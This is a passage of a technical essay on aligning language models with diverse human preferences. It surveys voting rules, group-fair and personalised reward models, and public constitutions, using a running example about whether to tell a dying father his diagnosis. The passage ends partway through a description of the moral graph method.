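Let $p$ be the maximal lottery and $q$ the policy with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half of the votes, so the left side is not negative. Therefore $U(q)/U(p)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which is the expression above. Borda's rule compares each answer with the average candidate rather than with the best policy, so the proof has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

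The gap between the methods widens when training penalises distance from the base model. Gölz and colleagues describe three answers, a, b and c. Most users value c highly, a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, but the base model almost never produces it. The reward model therefore learns about a and b from their comparisons with c, in which b does slightly better than a because of the minority's votes. Since the penalty keeps the policy away from c, training favours b, which hardly anyone wants. The loss in such cases can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee because its opponents are policies under the same constraint. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared answers are drawn from the base model itself.

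These results don't solve the problem of the missing unit, because the assumptions already include one. Using a single $\eta$ for everyone assumes that two people who waver equally often between two answers care equally about the difference. The model would therefore treat a rater who always picks the shorter answer as having a strong preference. The results also depend on the scale from 0 to 1. If the family group's true values were half of those in the table, S would average 0.49 and F 0.38. With perfectly consistent raters, the maximal lottery would still choose F and lose a factor of 1.29, and no one could tell from the votes whether this had happened.

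A rule that achieves good average welfare can also leave particular groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion by comparing each group's welfare with that of the best single lottery for that group. They used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and coffee expertise. Compared with serving coffees at random, Nash learning for the whole population raised average welfare but lowered welfare for several groups. Distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random serving.

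Random choice did worse when a language model playing various personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Its worst-group distortion was 1.74, partly because two of the answers were wrong, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. The method that Brodkey and colleagues propose reached 1.08 for coffee and 1.07 for the sky question, but it gives different lotteries to users in different groups. Its guarantee covers only groups that the developer named before training. The study also treats one person's rating as equal to the same rating from anyone else, which is easier to accept for coffee than for advice about a dying parent.

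### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the maxmin rule into a training method. They first learn a reward function $r_u$ for each group $u$. At every step of training, they find the group with the lowest average score under the current policy and adjust the policy to suit that group. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

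Their first experiment trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. A majority of 80 percent preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20 percent preferred short ones. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model, and short, positive ones when trained with maxmin. But the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups. The experiment shows that standard training can neglect a minority needlessly, but it does not test a real conflict like the one between F and S.

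The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and had GPT-4 play the users. As one of two groups grew from half of the users to ten elevenths, a single reward model's accuracy for the other group fell from 70 to 42 percent. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's:

| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56% | 52% |
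| One reward model, ten to one | 55% | 45% |
| Maxmin | 57.5% | 60% |

Maxmin helped the smaller group considerably, apparently without hurting the larger one. Two other pairs of groups showed a similar pattern with smaller gains. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, and GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

Identifying the worst-off group is harder. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of a group's scores doesn't change any predicted choice. But it can change which group has the lowest average, just as raising the autonomy group's numbers by 0.2 switched maxmin from S to F. Developers can set the zero point by convention, for example by shifting each group's scores so that the base model's answers average zero. This assumes that the base model serves all groups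 equally well, which is doubtful if its answers mostly lean towards secular values and self-expression.

Later work has mostly addressed other difficulties. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses minorities so small that the reward function for them is inaccurate. It learns traits that the groups have in common, and reduces to the 2024 method when they have none. This should help if the groups differ only in how they weigh the same considerations, but it could blur a minority framework that uses different considerations. *MPO* (2025) proposes combining policies after training because maxmin and the other common approach, maximising a weighted sum of rewards, both have practical drawbacks. Brodkey and colleagues aim for more than maxmin does, since they compare every named group with the best that a single lottery could do for it. None of these methods establishes a common unit for groups with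 different frameworks.

### Who sets the weights

A weighted sum makes the weights explicit, but someone still has to choose them. With the original numbers, the average favours F if the family group has more than 8/15 (about 53 percent) of the weight. A panel that is 60 percent family group therefore gives F, while an evenly split panel gives S. Whoever recruits the raters can change the advice by changing the mix of groups, even if the rule and each group's views stay the same.

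In standard training, a group's weight is its share of the comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues define this share for each pair of answers, so the weight can vary between prompts depending on who rated them.

Even if a rule ignores group size, someone still has to decide what counts as a group, and that decision can change the result. The unweighted Nash product chose S when there was one family group and one autonomy group. If the developer splits the family group in two, perhaps by religion, and both halves keep the same values, F scores $1\times1\times0.2=0.2$ and S scores $0.3\times0.3\times1=0.09$, so F wins. Giving each group an exponent equal to its share of users prevents splits from changing the result, but F then wins even without the split, by 0.53 to 0.49. Splitting a group into identical halves does not affect maxmin. But if the developer recognises a small subgroup that values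 S at only 0.1, that subgroup alone can switch the result to F.

Developers could base the weights on who uses the model, since users have to live with its advice, but a group's moral weight would then depend on the company's sales. Giving every framework equal weight would protect small communities but could reward anyone who can present one view as several. Conitzer and colleagues start from the *stakeholders*, the people the system affects. The daughter's father is one, although he neither rated the answers nor asked the question. Some stakeholders, such as small children, would need others to represent them.

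Since no developer can ask every stakeholder, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample, as for a citizens' assembly, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They note that, up to 2024, researchers and companies had mostly found raters through online labour platforms and contractors. An assembly has more authority to set weights than a recruiter does, but someone has to decide who is eligible for it and how many seats each community gets. Whoever decides can at least publish how far the weights would have to move before the model's answer changed, which is about seven percentage points for the daughter's question.

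## Learning several reward functions instead of one

No single answer suits both groups in the daughter's case, but a model that could identify a user's group could give each group its preferred answer. With the values used to compare the voting rules, the family group would then get 1 from F (follow the family's wish) and the autonomy group would get 1 from S (ask the father first). By comparison, always giving F produces an average of 0.68, and the most equal mixture of F and S gives each group about 0.63. Giving each group its own answer also doesn't require a common unit for comparing their values, because rescaling a group's values doesn't change which answer it likes best.

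The problem returns when the model is unsure whom it serves. F is the better choice only if this daughter has more than an 8/15 chance of belonging to the family group, the same threshold as for that group's weight in the average. Doubling the autonomy group's values would raise the threshold to 70 percent. Putting people in the wrong group also removes much of the benefit. A model that placed 64 percent of each group correctly would average 0.73, not much better than giving everyone F. Developers therefore need training data that preserve enough of the disagreement to show who wants what.

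### Keeping every rating

The smallest step is to train on all the ratings instead of a majority label. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same answer differed by at least one point on the five-point scale in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

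| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it hides disagreement. Ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. Majority labels may have done worse mainly because they discard how toxic people found an answer. Consistent with this, the study also found that a five-point scale worked 22 percent better than a yes-or-no one. The unanimous ratings probably did badly because they covered only about 15 percent of the answers.

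Each version of the data still produced one model for everyone. A lower toxicity score from one automatic judge doesn't show that the model suits more people.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also record that an answer divides people. In *distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on Borda scores, the model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ is

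$$P(y\succ z)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(z)^2}}\right)$$

Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. An answer that sometimes beats excellent alternatives and sometimes loses to poor ones gets a wide spread. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two camps of raters as two peaks. Both versions work with ordinary anonymous comparisons, and collecting more of them does not remove the spread.

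The method also calculates $r^2$ for a whole dataset, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from hidden context, such as who was judging. For the daughter's three answers, the groups' values give an $r^2$ of only 0.14.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With the first version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the second, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two standards lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. But 0.53 was the value for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second, so developers can only compare values from the same version.

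The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
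| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, using the mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of scores, using the low end | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of the predicted spread (its 1st percentile), which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Predicting a spread did not help by itself, since the fourth model did worse than the standard one.

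In the daughter's case, the same caution would favour S. The rule is nearly the same as maxmin over groups, because any view held by more than 1 percent of raters could block an answer. This much caution is reasonable for instructions that could injure someone, but harder to justify when a small minority objects to a family's customs.

A spread also doesn't show how judgments of different answers are correlated. The formula treats the scores of two answers as independent, as if a different rater had judged each one. Every rater prefers S to T (tell him everything now), but if we draw the values of S and T independently from the two groups, S scores higher only 76 percent of the time. The model can learn that people disagree about both F and S, but not that the people who like F best like S less than the others do.

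### A reward model for each group

A developer can keep that information by fitting a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and serving each user from their own group's model. This requires a group label for every rater during training and for every user afterwards.

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are smaller than the one between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. The scores also reflect GPT-4o-mini's standards. Black participants had rated the original answers as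 more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the two groups may understand emotional awareness differently. The scores therefore don't show which model Black users would prefer.

People in the same group also disagreed with each other a good deal. Chance-corrected agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A group's reward model averages over these differences, just as a single model does for the whole population, so someone whose views are unusual for their group gets advice that suits a stereotype of the group.

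Developers can instead infer the groups from raters' choices. A common method is *k-means clustering*:

1. Describe each rater by a list of numbers, such as the average embedding of the answers they preferred.
2. Choose the number of groups, $k$, and place $k$ centres among the raters.
3. Assign each rater to the nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average position of its raters, and repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

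The developer then fits one reward model per cluster. This requires rater identifiers and enough comparisons from each rater to assign them to a cluster. *P-GenRM* (2026) applies k-means to embeddings of users' preferences to produce prototypes of typical users, which help with new users who have given little feedback. It then adjusts the prototypes using users' past choices, because similarly worded preferences may not predict the same choices.

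The clusters may reflect style rather than values, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups that differed in style, with 20 artificial raters who liked concise answers, 20 who liked detailed ones and 20 who liked technical ones. With one reward model per cluster, accuracy over 971 comparisons from these raters rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

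This is weak evidence for the method. The groups were designed to prefer answers of different lengths and styles, and the clustering program received the length of each rater's preferred answers. Even so, its clusters only partly matched the true groups (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Gopinadh and colleagues blame the single model's failure on a majority that outweighed two minorities, but all three groups had the same number of raters. The single model was also less accurate than chance (50 percent), so almost any alternative would have looked good. The researchers did not train a language model on the rewards.

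Reward estimates are also less precise for small groups. With 10,000 ratings split 60 to 40, the margin of error on F's lead was 0.04. For a group that supplies 5 percent of those ratings and splits the same way, it is 0.18. Dividing people into smaller groups makes the members of each more alike but leaves less data per group.

### Ensembles that reproduce the split

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an *ensemble* without sorting raters into groups. An ensemble is a small set of reward functions with weights that sum to one. It is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer one answer equals the share of raters who do. For the five raters, one function with a weight of 0.6 could rank F, S, T and another with a weight of 0.4 could rank S, T, F. Together they match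 the raters' split on all three pairs exactly. No single ranking can do that, because it has to put either F or S above the other, and the raters are divided on that pair.

With $P$ for the raters' share and $\hat p$ for the ensemble's, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat p(y\succ z)-P(y\succ z)\right)^2\right]$$

The researchers prove that the number of functions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the population. As in an opinion poll, one can pick $k$ raters at random and have each function copy one rater's rankings. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one answer in a pair, the squared error on that pair will average $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one choice of raters must do as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for an error of 0.01.

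Developers do not know anyone's full ranking, though, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore build an ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first reward model to the share of raters who chose each answer. Then they calculate the differences between the ensemble's shares and the raters' on every pair, fit another model to those differences, and readjust all the weights. They repeat this until the ensemble stops improving. The method needs several ratings for each pair but no rater identifiers.

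The tests used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and a dataset with automatic scorers in place of people. On prompts left out of training, two to four reward functions matched the votes better than any single ranking could, even one that always sided with the majority. The gains levelled off at around six functions.

The best single ranking is a fairly easy standard to beat. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which gives probabilities as well as a ranking, has an error of 0.03 for the five raters, compared with 0.11 for the best single ranking. A defender of the standard could reply that strong optimisation nearly always gives the top-ranked answer, so only the ranking would affect what users see.

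Calibration also does not show that the functions represent real people. If every rater chose F over S 60 percent of the time, the ensemble would still give 60 percent of its weight to functions that always rank F above S and 40 percent to functions that always rank S above F, though no rater holds either fixed ranking. Several ensembles can also fit the same anonymous comparisons. If raters split evenly on every pair of answers, half may rank them F, S, T and the rest the reverse, so that S is nobody's favourite. Or half may rank them S, F, T and the rest the reverse, so that S is the favourite of half the raters. Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this ambiguity and aim only to find one ensemble that fits.

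An ensemble could also include a function with extreme views. The researchers prove that developers can remove such outliers without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when opinion is closely divided. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63 percent, so even the best ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen rater at least 37 percent of the time. Under the theorem, a function is an outlier only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best one does, which here means more than 74 percent of the time.

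If raters do give full rankings, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, offer another way to choose a small set. They reduce $n$ rankings to $k$ and define three kinds of proportionality. In each, support from $t\cdot n/k$ of the raters guarantees a feature of their rankings a place in at least $t$ of the $k$ output rankings:

- *Positional proportionality* protects an answer's place among the top few.
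- *Pairwise proportionality* protects a preference for one answer over another.
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions* protects a group that puts the same set of answers at the top, in whatever order.

The first and third are always possible, and a computer can quickly find a suitable set. The second is sometimes impossible, but never when rankings are single-peaked, as the five raters' rankings are.

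Whether a group of raters is guaranteed a place depends on the number of output rankings. With two rankings, a group needs 2.5 of the five raters to be guaranteed a place, so two copies of F, S, T would satisfy all three conditions and leave out the two raters who prefer S. With three rankings, a group needs only 1.67 raters, so at least one ranking must put S first. A developer can therefore exclude a 40 percent minority by keeping the set small.

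A developer can then train a policy for each reward function in the ensemble. Users can choose among these policies, or the system can present several views in one answer. The system can also pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights, but this could again give two daughters opposite advice.

### Choosing whose predicted votes count

Some decisions need one verdict, such as whether a forum should remove a comment. *Jury learning* predicts every rater's vote and lets the developer decide which votes count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a network on three embeddings: one for the comment, one for the individual rater, and one for the groups the rater belonged to. The network uses these to predict how that person would rate a new comment.

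The developer then assigns the jury's seats, for example twelve, to people with chosen characteristics. The program draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and returns the median of those averages. Mispredicting a few jurors therefore has little effect on the result, but an error affecting most jurors would still distort it.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries in which the share of seats held by non-white people was 2.9 times their share of the dataset, and the share held by non-binary people was 31.5 times theirs. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a single pooled model. The study shows that the choice of jurors affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

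The mix of seats, like the weights of the groups, can determine whether the jury chooses F or S. A developer can use Gordon and colleagues' method to calculate the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the mix of seats. The developer can also change the jury with the topic. For advice about a dying parent, they might reserve some seats for people who have cared for one.

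Gordon and colleagues model individuals so that members of a group don't all get the same predicted vote. But many of their raters had judged only about 20 comments, and the model uses a group embedding to fill such gaps. The less a person has rated, the more their predicted vote is likely to resemble their group's average. The predicted vote for a seat given to an older Korean American could then reflect the stereotype that modelling individuals was supposed to avoid.

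### A reward function for each person

A full reward model for each person would require far more comparisons than anyone provides. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce the number by giving everyone the same small set of basis reward functions, $R_1,\ldots,R_B$. Each user $u$ has a weight for each function, and

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{u,b}\,R_b(x,y)$$

Each person's weights are never negative and sum to one. Training fits the reward functions and everyone's weights together. For a new user, the functions stay fixed and only the weights have to be learned, which may take just a few comparisons. Film recommendation services use the same idea.

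If the two basis functions were the values of the family and autonomy groups, a daughter with more than 8/15 of her weight on the family function would get F. Unlike group models, the method can represent people between the two groups. But it represents people only by their weights on the shared functions, so a consideration that none of those functions captures has no effect for anyone.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats shared features with separate weights for each user as the standard approach in this field. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) varies this by giving each user a small adjustment to the reward model itself, with one component common to all the adjustments. For image generation, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) adds a personal deviation to a shared component and penalises large deviations, so that the rewards learned for people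 with few comparisons stay close to the population's.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe made better predictions for new users than earlier methods. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) got lower accuracy when they tried to reproduce LoRe's results in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that a bug in the released data preparation had affected the published figures.

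Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether personal weights help. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, and allowed negative weights so that one user can dislike what another likes. On 200 English-speaking users from the Community Alignment dataset, their model predicted 67 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 64 percent for the reward model they started from and about 61 percent for LoRe. But setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from the shared part.

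Personal weights gave no improvement even for users with at least 200 comparisons, and they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for new users with five. They also had no reliable benefit on PRISM, which has much less data per person.

A method that missed real differences would give the same results, so the researchers tested theirs on differences they had planted. In artificial data with 60 personas, a persona's own reward function predicted its choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than another persona's did. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54 to 83 percent. So the method can find strong differences of the kind it was designed to detect, but it might miss weaker ones or ones that the embeddings don't represent.

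The embeddings came from a reward model already trained to score answers for everyone, so they may have lost some of what people disagree about. The Community Alignment dataset's preset prompts also left out health and politics. The result is a good reason to doubt that personal weights learned from everyday comparisons will predict much, but it doesn't show that people have the same priorities when, for example, a parent is dying.

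### Using individual data to train one policy

Information about individuals is also useful when everyone will get the same model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study *direct alignment*, the family of methods, including direct preference optimization, that don't use a reward model. They assume several types of user, each with its own reward function, and aim to maximize the average reward across users.

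Suppose there are two types of equal size. One scores F two points above S, and the other scores S six points above F. On average, S leads by two points. But S wins 12 percent of the first type's choices and 99.8 percent of the second's, so it wins 56 percent of the pooled choices, which implies a lead of only 0.23 points. Procaccia and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the true average from anonymous data.

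If the developer has pairs of comparisons by the same person, the method can estimate how much the lead varies between users. Write $\Delta$ for one user's lead and $\bar\Delta$ for the average. Then the share of choices is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\Delta)\right]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve and $\sigma''$ its second derivative. Standard training uses only the first term on the right. The second corrects for disagreement, but the approximation works only when the types are fairly close. In this example, it predicts that S wins 24 percent of the time instead of 56, so it overcorrects badly.

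A developer who gets a judgment from every type on every pair can find the correct average. Both types choose S 11.9 percent of the time and both choose F 0.2 percent of the time. The exact ratio between these is $e^4$, and 4 is the sum of S's leads, six minus two. Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average of two. This method uses only the cases in which the types agree, about 12 percent of the total. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method can use the other cases and still be sure of reaching the right policy. To use all the data, a developer has to train individual reward models, which takes extra computation and storage.

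These calculations assume, like those about distortion, that people who waver equally often have equally much at stake.

### The case for personal models and its limits

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop looking for one shared standard, because every way of combining preferences involves a choice of values and the result suits an average user who may not exist. People whose tastes differ from the majority's on several points get a model that fails them on every one. Gârbacea claims that personalized models would help these people without making anyone else worse off. She cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a test of how well models adapt to individual users.

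The argument is strongest for matters such as technical depth or formality, where an expert and a beginner can each have what they want, and weaker for moral advice. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on two of the main datasets of varied human preferences, so developers can't assume LaMP's gains would carry over. Gârbacea points out that a person's preferences also change with the situation. A daughter who wants brisk, confident answers at work may want something different when she asks about her father.

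A more basic worry is that personalisation may reinforce what people already think. The family group's value of 1 for F reflects its members' present views. If the model always gives them F, they may never hear why someone would ask the father first, and so have no reason to reconsider. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer a small ensemble to a model for every user. Gârbacea also accepts that personalisation could create filter bubbles, lock in people's values and make manipulation easier.

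Her reply is *bounded personalisation*, in which models adapt to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. This would work well for limits that nearly everyone accepts, such as a ban on helping someone poison a relative. But somebody has to set the limits, and people's frameworks also differ on what they should be. If a developer counts hiding a diagnosis as harm to the patient, the limits rule out F for everyone. If not, the model may help families withhold information that many patients want.

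Even if the model knew exactly what each user valued, that would not settle a decision that several people share. Suppose the daughter belongs to the family group and her brother to the autonomy group. Each asks the model for advice and gets the answer they value most. But if the brother asks their father how much he wants to know, the daughter can no longer keep the matter from him. Both groups scored 1 only because the calculation counted the person asking and left out everyone else, including the father. A hospital's disclosure policy and a forum's moderation rules raise the same problem on a larger scale. Personalised advice means that the family, rather than the developer, has to resolve the disagreement, and that may well be the right arrangement.

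## Seeking agreement on principles and procedures instead of ratings

A hospital needs one policy on disclosing diagnoses, so it can't follow both the daughter's view and her brother's. People who rank the model's answers differently may still accept the same policy.

Suppose the hospital asks every new patient, before any tests, who should hear the results. People who favour patient autonomy and people who think the family should shield the patient can both accept this without accepting each other's reasons. The first group can accept it because the patient chooses. The second can accept it because many patients from families like theirs will name a relative, and because a question that everyone gets on arrival doesn't suggest bad news.

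The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks can endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that holds only while neither side is strong enough to win. The hospital's rule would be a *modus vivendi* if the family camp planned to abolish it after gaining a majority on the board.

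Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, but Iason Gabriel applied similar ideas to AI in 2020. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as being that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than for the true moral theory. The process for choosing these principles should give no party an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike the result may then still accept it.

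Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that developers must be able to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects, and that following the user's intentions doesn't meet this standard. On this account, the father has a claim even though he never uses the model, and the daughter isn't entitled to what she wants just because she asked.

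People can also disagree about which procedures are fair. Someone who thinks elders should settle family matters may reject a vote in which a student counts as much as a grandmother. So the procedure also needs an overlapping consensus, which may be easier to reach than agreement on the father's case but is not guaranteed.

### A constitution from public votes

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, replaces some human comparisons with a written list of principles. A language model reads two answers and a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that better fits the principle. The developer trains the reward model on these choices. Huang and colleagues let members of the public write the list.

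They recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 statements remained after moderation. A program then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement $s$ received a score called *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

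$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Like the unweighted Nash product, this score does not depend on the size of the groups, so the smaller group can block a statement. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement scoring 0.72 would narrowly miss it.

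*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is too harsh in the case of the two groups the program found, because the score protects both, but it doesn't protect smaller groups. Suppose a community makes up 5 percent of participants, and the program puts all of its members in the larger group, which had about two thirds of participants. If they all reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.92.

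Participants agreed on a good deal. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's, but placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

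The public's model also matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys less closely, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. A public that agrees on impartiality can therefore get a model that reflects its opinions less closely.

None of this shows that the participants would agree about particular cases. All five raters could vote for the principle of choosing the most respectful answer, although three would take that to mean respecting the family's wish and two respecting the father. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may share a principle but disagree about how to implement it. They included each principle independently and left the trade-offs between them to the model. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted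 that researchers had yet to investigate this for individual principles.

Selecting for broad agreement may favour vague principles, because nobody has a reason to oppose a principle that rules nothing out. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) cites an example from the public constitution: "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." This principle could support any of the three answers to the daughter.

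Asking people about particular answers as well as principles would expose this problem. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) did something similar. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge model answers to contested prompts, then compared their judgments with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The judgments largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI revised parts of it where they did not. This tests a company's principles against the public's judgments, but the company still chooses the prompts and decides which revisions to make.

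### Statements written by a language model

Polis can only select from the statements people submit, but a language model can also draft a new one that more participants would accept. The best-known example is the *Habermas machine*, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants.

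People in the United Kingdom discussed political questions in small groups, with the machine as mediator. Each member wrote an opinion. A language model then drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a winning statement. The members criticised this statement, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which had not generally happened in the deliberative polls that List and colleagues studied.

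The result is encouraging, but people who endorse the same statement may still apply it differently. All five raters might endorse "Families should break bad news gently and respect what the patient wants to know." Those whose top choice was F (follow the family's wish) could then say that the father has shown no wish to know, while those whose top choice was S (ask the father first) could say that nobody has found out. A skilled drafter can find common ground or hide a disagreement behind ambiguous wording, and people may endorse the statement either way. To check which has happened, a developer could ask everyone who endorsed the statement to apply it separately to the same cases.

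*Generative social choice* uses a language model to write several statements that together represent the range of opinion. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), 100 participants gave their opinions in free text, and the procedure reduced these to a slate of five statements intended to represent them proportionally. One standard of proportional representation, *justified representation*, requires here that if any 20 participants would all accept the same statement, at least one of them must accept a statement on the slate. This requirement is fairly weak, since the other 19 may accept nothing on the slate.

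A later version of the method could write broad statements but had trouble getting them into its final slates. According to *Generative Social Choice* (2025), the slates often contained several statements with similar content. The algorithm first looks for statements that a group rates very highly. It typically drafts a consensus statement that most people with similar views support, but too few of them rate it highly enough for it to be selected. It then writes and selects a shorter statement for a subset of those people. When the algorithm later lowers the rating it requires, the consensus statement no longer has enough unrepresented supporters to qualify, because the shorter statement already represents some of them. The paper attributes this partly to the small amount of data on each person, since many participants made only a few points, which a short statement can cover.

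A slate can summarize a disagreement well. For the daughter's question, it might include one statement about the family's duty to protect the father and another about his right to decide. Both camps could see their views in it, but it would not settle which policy the hospital should adopt.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues try to get closer to particular cases. They interviewed 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, about three divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what to do. The others concerned a boy who refused to do his homework and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process has four steps:

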